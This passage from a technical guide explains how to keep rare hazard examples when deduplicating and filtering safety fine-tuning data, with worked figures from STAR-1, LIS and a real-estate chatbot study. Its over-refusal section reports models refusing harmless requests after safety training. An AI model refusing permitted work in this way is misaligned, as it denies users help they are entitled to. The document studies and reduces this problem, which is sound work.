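### A separate threshold for safety data

Setting a higher duplicate threshold for safety data takes less work, since the developer only has to know which examples are safety data. *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot* (Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Zillow, an American property company, developed with university researchers. The safety data contained about 10,000 questions that could lead a chatbot to break laws against discrimination in housing and lending, such as a request for a mostly white neighborhood.

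The program took the users' questions in random order and kept each one only if its similarity to every question already kept was no higher than the threshold.

| Data | Threshold | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.90 | 20,000 | 16,610 | 83% |
| Dialogues | 0.90 | 2,000 | 1,716 | 86% |
| Safety questions | 0.95 | 10,000 | 7,162 | 72% |

The safety data still lost the largest fraction, and its share of the dataset fell from 31% to 28%, probably because the safety questions covered a much narrower subject. The higher threshold probably kept far more safety questions than a threshold of 0.90 would have, but a developer can't assume that it will preserve the share of safety data.

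After deduplication, Madani and colleagues trained models on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining safety data. They found that more safety data could improve compliance but make the model less helpful, and used only 25%, or roughly 1,800 examples, in the final model. If both steps treated a rare kind of question like the rest, 10 examples of it would shrink to about 7 after deduplication and 2 after the final cut. A rule that protects rare cases therefore has to apply at every step that removes data.

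A threshold of 0.95 also doesn't protect every decisive detail, such as the one word that separated withholding a study drug from administering it in Frias's tests. If annotators wrote the 100 rare pairs from a template, a higher threshold would keep more useless copies along with the useful variants.

### Extra weight for the survivors

Counting each of the 20 surviving pairs five times gives them the same total weight as the original 100. If the filter removed only 5% of the pool, this restores their share to about 0.1%. If it removed half the pool, a weight of 2.5 restores that share, and a weight of 5 would double it. But the model still trains on only 20 cases, and extra weight on the coin pair teaches it nothing about a battery pair that the filter removed.

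Extra weight also has less effect as the model learns a pair. In reward-model training and DPO, the push that each pair gives to the gap between its two scores is proportional to:

weight × (1 − P(better answer preferred))

A pair the model hasn't learned, with a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 1, gives a push of 0.5. Once the model has learned a pair and its probability is 0.95, the push is 0.05, or 0.25 with a weight of 5. A pair about a new situation that was lost to filtering could therefore have taught the model more than a familiar pair with five times the weight. More training on 20 familiar pairs may mostly teach the model their wording.

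Some evidence supports giving rare preferences more weight. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO widened the score gaps in favor of majority preferences, while the gaps for minority preferences became even more negative. This finding applies only loosely to hazards because a crisis pair, unlike a minority preference, is rare without contradicting most of the other pairs.

Changing the weights can also have side effects. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers where DPO learns either the desired result or the opposite, depending on the relative number of comparisons between them, even with unlimited data. A developer who changes the weights should therefore retest the model on ordinary requests as well as on the hazard.

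### STAR-1's balancing rule

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) combined strict filtering with a rule that protects small categories. They wanted a very small safety dataset for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

| Step | Prompts left | Kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Collect harmful prompts from 18 sources | 529,816 | |
| Remove near-duplicates | 40,961 | 7.7% |
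| Keep only examples with top marks from a judge | 2,368 | 5.8% |
| Balance categories and sources | 1,000 | 42% |

The deduplication compared prompts by shared runs of words, word frequencies and embeddings, with a similarity threshold of 0.7 for the embeddings. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote reasoning and an answer for each remaining prompt. GPT-4o scored these out of 10 for safety, for citing only the relevant policy rules, and for sound reasoning. An example needed 10 on all three to be kept.

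For the last step, every example gets a discard score:

discard score = source's share × category's share, if both shares are at least average

discard score = 0, otherwise

The program removes the example with the highest score, recalculates the shares, and repeats until 1,000 examples remain. If one source supplies 30% of the examples and one category makes up 20%, an example from both scores 0.06. An example from the same source in a category with a 3% share scores 0, so it stays.

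If the rare hazard in the example pool had its own category, this rule alone would keep all 100 pairs while halving the pool. In STAR-1, however, the rule ran last, after the other steps had removed more than 99.5% of the prompts. If those steps removed a hazard's prompts at the same rate as all others, a hazard with 100 prompts had a 64% chance of having none left when the rule ran. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the final dataset is still uneven because some categories had few high-quality examples.

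The rule also depends on the list of categories. STAR-1 has eight: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, criminal behavior, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. None is specifically for weapons of mass destruction. A request for help making a nerve agent would probably count as violence or criminal behavior, so the rule could remove it as another example of a common category. The researchers also left out prompts that GPT-4o labeled "Other", which they describe as harmless or borderline, but a hazard that nobody had defined could get the same label.

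Fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the average safety score of five reasoning models by 40 points. This doesn't show that the balancing rule helped, because the comparisons tested other parts of the method. For example, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with an average mark of 7.7 gave safety scores 11.9 points lower than fine-tuning on the 1,000 with top marks.

### LIS and safety-related features

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, replace fixed categories with features inside a language model. Their dataset, Less is Safer (LIS), relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal state into a long list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Each number is a feature that ideally responds to one recognizable subject. One feature they found responds to biological weapons.

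The selection has three steps:

1. Run every prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and record which features are active anywhere in it.
2. Compare how often each feature is active in safety data and in general data, and keep those that are more common in the safety data.
3. Repeatedly add the prompt that covers the most new safety features per word.

The second step gives each feature a score. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

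score = log(p_safe / (1 − p_safe)) − log(p_general / (1 − p_general))

Here p_safe and p_general are the fractions of prompts in each dataset that activate the feature. A feature active in 0.1% of safety prompts and 0.01% of general ones scores about 2.3, as does a feature active in 50% of safety prompts and 9.1% of general ones. The method keeps every feature with a positive score, and each one counts once in the third step. The first prompt about a rare hazard can therefore count as much as the first prompt about a common one.

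This makes it less likely that a hazard disappears completely, but it doesn't preserve many examples. If the 100 rare pairs all activate the same features, selecting one covers those features and the other 99 add no coverage. Disguised cases may not qualify at all, because features for pets and microchips are presumably more common in general data and the second step would discard them. The microchip conversation would count only if the signs of distress activated some other feature.

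### Why LIS divides by length

Long prompts activate more features, so ranking prompts by a simple feature count favors long ones, many of which are jailbreaks. Li and colleagues tested the effect by choosing 1,200 prompts from the TRIDENT data in several ways and fine-tuning the same model on each set. The table shows how often the model gave unsafe answers.

| Test | Random | K-means | Most new features | Most new features per word |
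|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 1.7% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| S-Eval, simple requests | 8.0% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| SALAD-Bench, simple requests | 3.5% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| S-Eval, jailbreaks | 24.3% | 24.4% | 16.9% | 17.3% |
| SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks | 19.7% | 17.8% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak Distillation | 21.3% | 19.4% | 17.4% | 16.8% |

When examples were prioritized by their number of new safety features, without dividing by length, the model resisted jailbreaks better than after random selection but handled simple harmful requests worse. Dividing by length removed this trade-off. However, it could give crisis conversations too little priority, because signs of distress may be spread over a long conversation, and a 300-word conversation needs 20 times as many new safety features as a 15-word question to get the same priority.

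One comparison weakens the evidence that coverage itself matters. Li and colleagues also trained a model on prompts chosen to cover as few safety features as possible. Averaged over the six tests, it gave unsafe answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 13.1% for random selection and 8.9% for the adjusted method. If coverage were the main reason for the adjusted method's improvement, minimizing it should have produced noticeably more unsafe answers than random selection did.

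### What the main LIS result measures

Half of the 2,400 examples in the finished dataset teach the model to handle harmful requests. The other 1,200 are harmless prompts that look dangerous. One language model rewrote each of these prompts until a safety classifier flagged it, and a second language model checked that it was still harmless. The table compares training sets of 2,400 examples on a Llama model with no earlier safety training.

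| Training data | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LIS | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Random safety data | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| Selected safety data only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless lookalikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

LIS gave a much better balance than random safety data, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection because the random set contained no harmless lookalikes. In the fairer comparison, between the two sets of safety data, selection reduced unsafe answers by only 0.2 points and increased refusals of harmless prompts by 4.4 points. The larger gains in the test with 1,200 prompts came from lighter training, with settings the researchers chose partly because they brought out differences between datasets.

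Mixing the two kinds of data therefore seems to explain most of the advantage. LIS also did better than the full WildJailbreak dataset, which has 262,000 examples and includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model trained on that full dataset gave unsafe answers 10.8% of the time and refused 28.5% of harmless prompts.

To test coverage, Li and colleagues had a language model label which features concern safety. The 1,200 selected prompts covered 91.7% of those features, compared with 70.8% for a random set. They acknowledge that such a small dataset may still miss some extreme scenarios.

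### Over-refusal

Adding safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on adversarial prompts reduced attack success on one test from 11.5% to 2–3%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts in the same style from about 21% to 74–84%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that the tendency to refuse harmless prompts appears early in fine-tuning.

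The risk is much smaller when a developer protects examples of just one rare hazard, since restoring 80 pairs changes only 0.16% of a 50,000-pair subset. Large minimums for many categories are riskier. A minimum of 1,000 pairs in each of 19 categories would take up 38% of the subset. The effect also depends on the answers in those pairs, and good answers in a crisis usually aren't refusals.

A few well-chosen harmless examples can reduce wrong refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples that matched the wording behind wrong refusals gave a better balance between safety and answering harmless prompts than about 22,000 general examples. Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless variants to STAR-1, which raised the score for answering harmless prompts from 68.9% to 78.1% but lowered the safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. In *Refuse without Refusal*, safety examples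 that explained the reasons for not helping, instead of using a standard refusal, also reduced wrong refusals at every size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples.

A protected list should therefore include harmless lookalikes. A developer who protects the battery message should protect the coin message too.

### Wrong labels and private details

Protecting a pair also preserves any mistake in its label, and extra weight increases the mistake's effect. Suppose 10% of the labels on the rare hazard are wrong. If 20 of 100 pairs remain after filtering and each has a weight of 5, there is a 13% chance that at least a fifth of the total weight is on wrong labels. With all 100 pairs at normal weight, the chance is about 0.2%.

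Some methods give suspicious labels less weight, which can work against protecting rare cases. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which trains image generators on preference pairs, reduces the weight of pairs that seem to express a minority preference. The researchers tested this by deliberately reversing some labels. The method makes sense when unusual pairs are mostly mistakes, but it could reduce the influence of a correct crisis pair that the model gets wrong. For a small protected list, having experts check the labels is safer. At two minutes each, 100 pairs would take a little over three hours.

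Real conversations with people in distress also raise a privacy problem. A list that exempts them from deduplication could keep repeated copies, which a model is more likely to memorize. The developer should still remove exact copies from the list and replace names, places and other identifying details, but must preserve details that affect the right answer, such as a child's age or the number of tablets someone has taken. Madani and colleagues removed personal information from all their data.

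### Hazards that nobody has named

Protected lists and minimum counts can't help with a hazard that nobody has thought of. Safety-related features might help if the hazard activates a feature that other safety data also activate. A simpler safeguard is to fill part of the subset at random before running the filter. If a tenth of the 50,000 places go to random pairs, about 5 of every 100 pairs on any hazard will survive, whatever the filter removes. If half do, about 25 will. However, the random part will be as repetitive as the original pool.

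### Writing new variants

A developer can also replace lost cases with new ones. Four new versions of each of the 20 surviving pairs would bring the total back to 100. If the deleted 80 are still available, restoring them is usually better, because they already have answers and labels, and some may come from real users. New versions are most useful when a hazard was scarce from the start, because a protected list can only preserve pairs that were already in the pool.

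Language models can write many variants quickly, but they tend to repeat themselves. To vary the questions for the real-estate chatbot, the researchers' program drew one of 90 topics at random each time, and GPT-4o listed 50 subtopics before writing a question that required knowledge of one. Even so, deduplication at 0.90 removed 17% of the 20,000 questions. The variants also need checking. A professional annotator who reviewed 200 of the rewritten prompts in LIS found 9% unsuitable.

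Prompts that disguise a crisis are harder to generate, because a model that misses veiled goodbyes may also struggle to write convincing ones or judge the responses to them. Clinicians or red teamers could write the first few and check the rest. The developer should add these variants after filtering, or exempt them from it, because a filter that compares prompts might delete most of them as near-duplicates.

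### Choosing a safeguard

The best safeguard depends on what the filter has removed:

| Loss | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|
| Exact copies or trivial rewordings | Extra weight for the survivors, if their share matters |
| Too few cases of a hazard with a reliable label | A minimum count, with random choice inside the category |
| A variant with a decisive difference, such as the battery | A protected list that also includes the harmless lookalike |
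| Many distinct safety examples that score just above the threshold | A higher threshold for safety data |
| Every example of a hazard that safety-related features can detect | Selection by those features |
| Disguised cases | A protected list of cases that people have found, plus new variants |
| A hazard that nobody has named | A random part of the subset |

Several of these rules can be used together without taking up many places. In the example pool, keeping all 1,089 flagged pairs and drawing another 5,000 at random would fill about 12% of the 50,000 places, and the filter could choose the rest.
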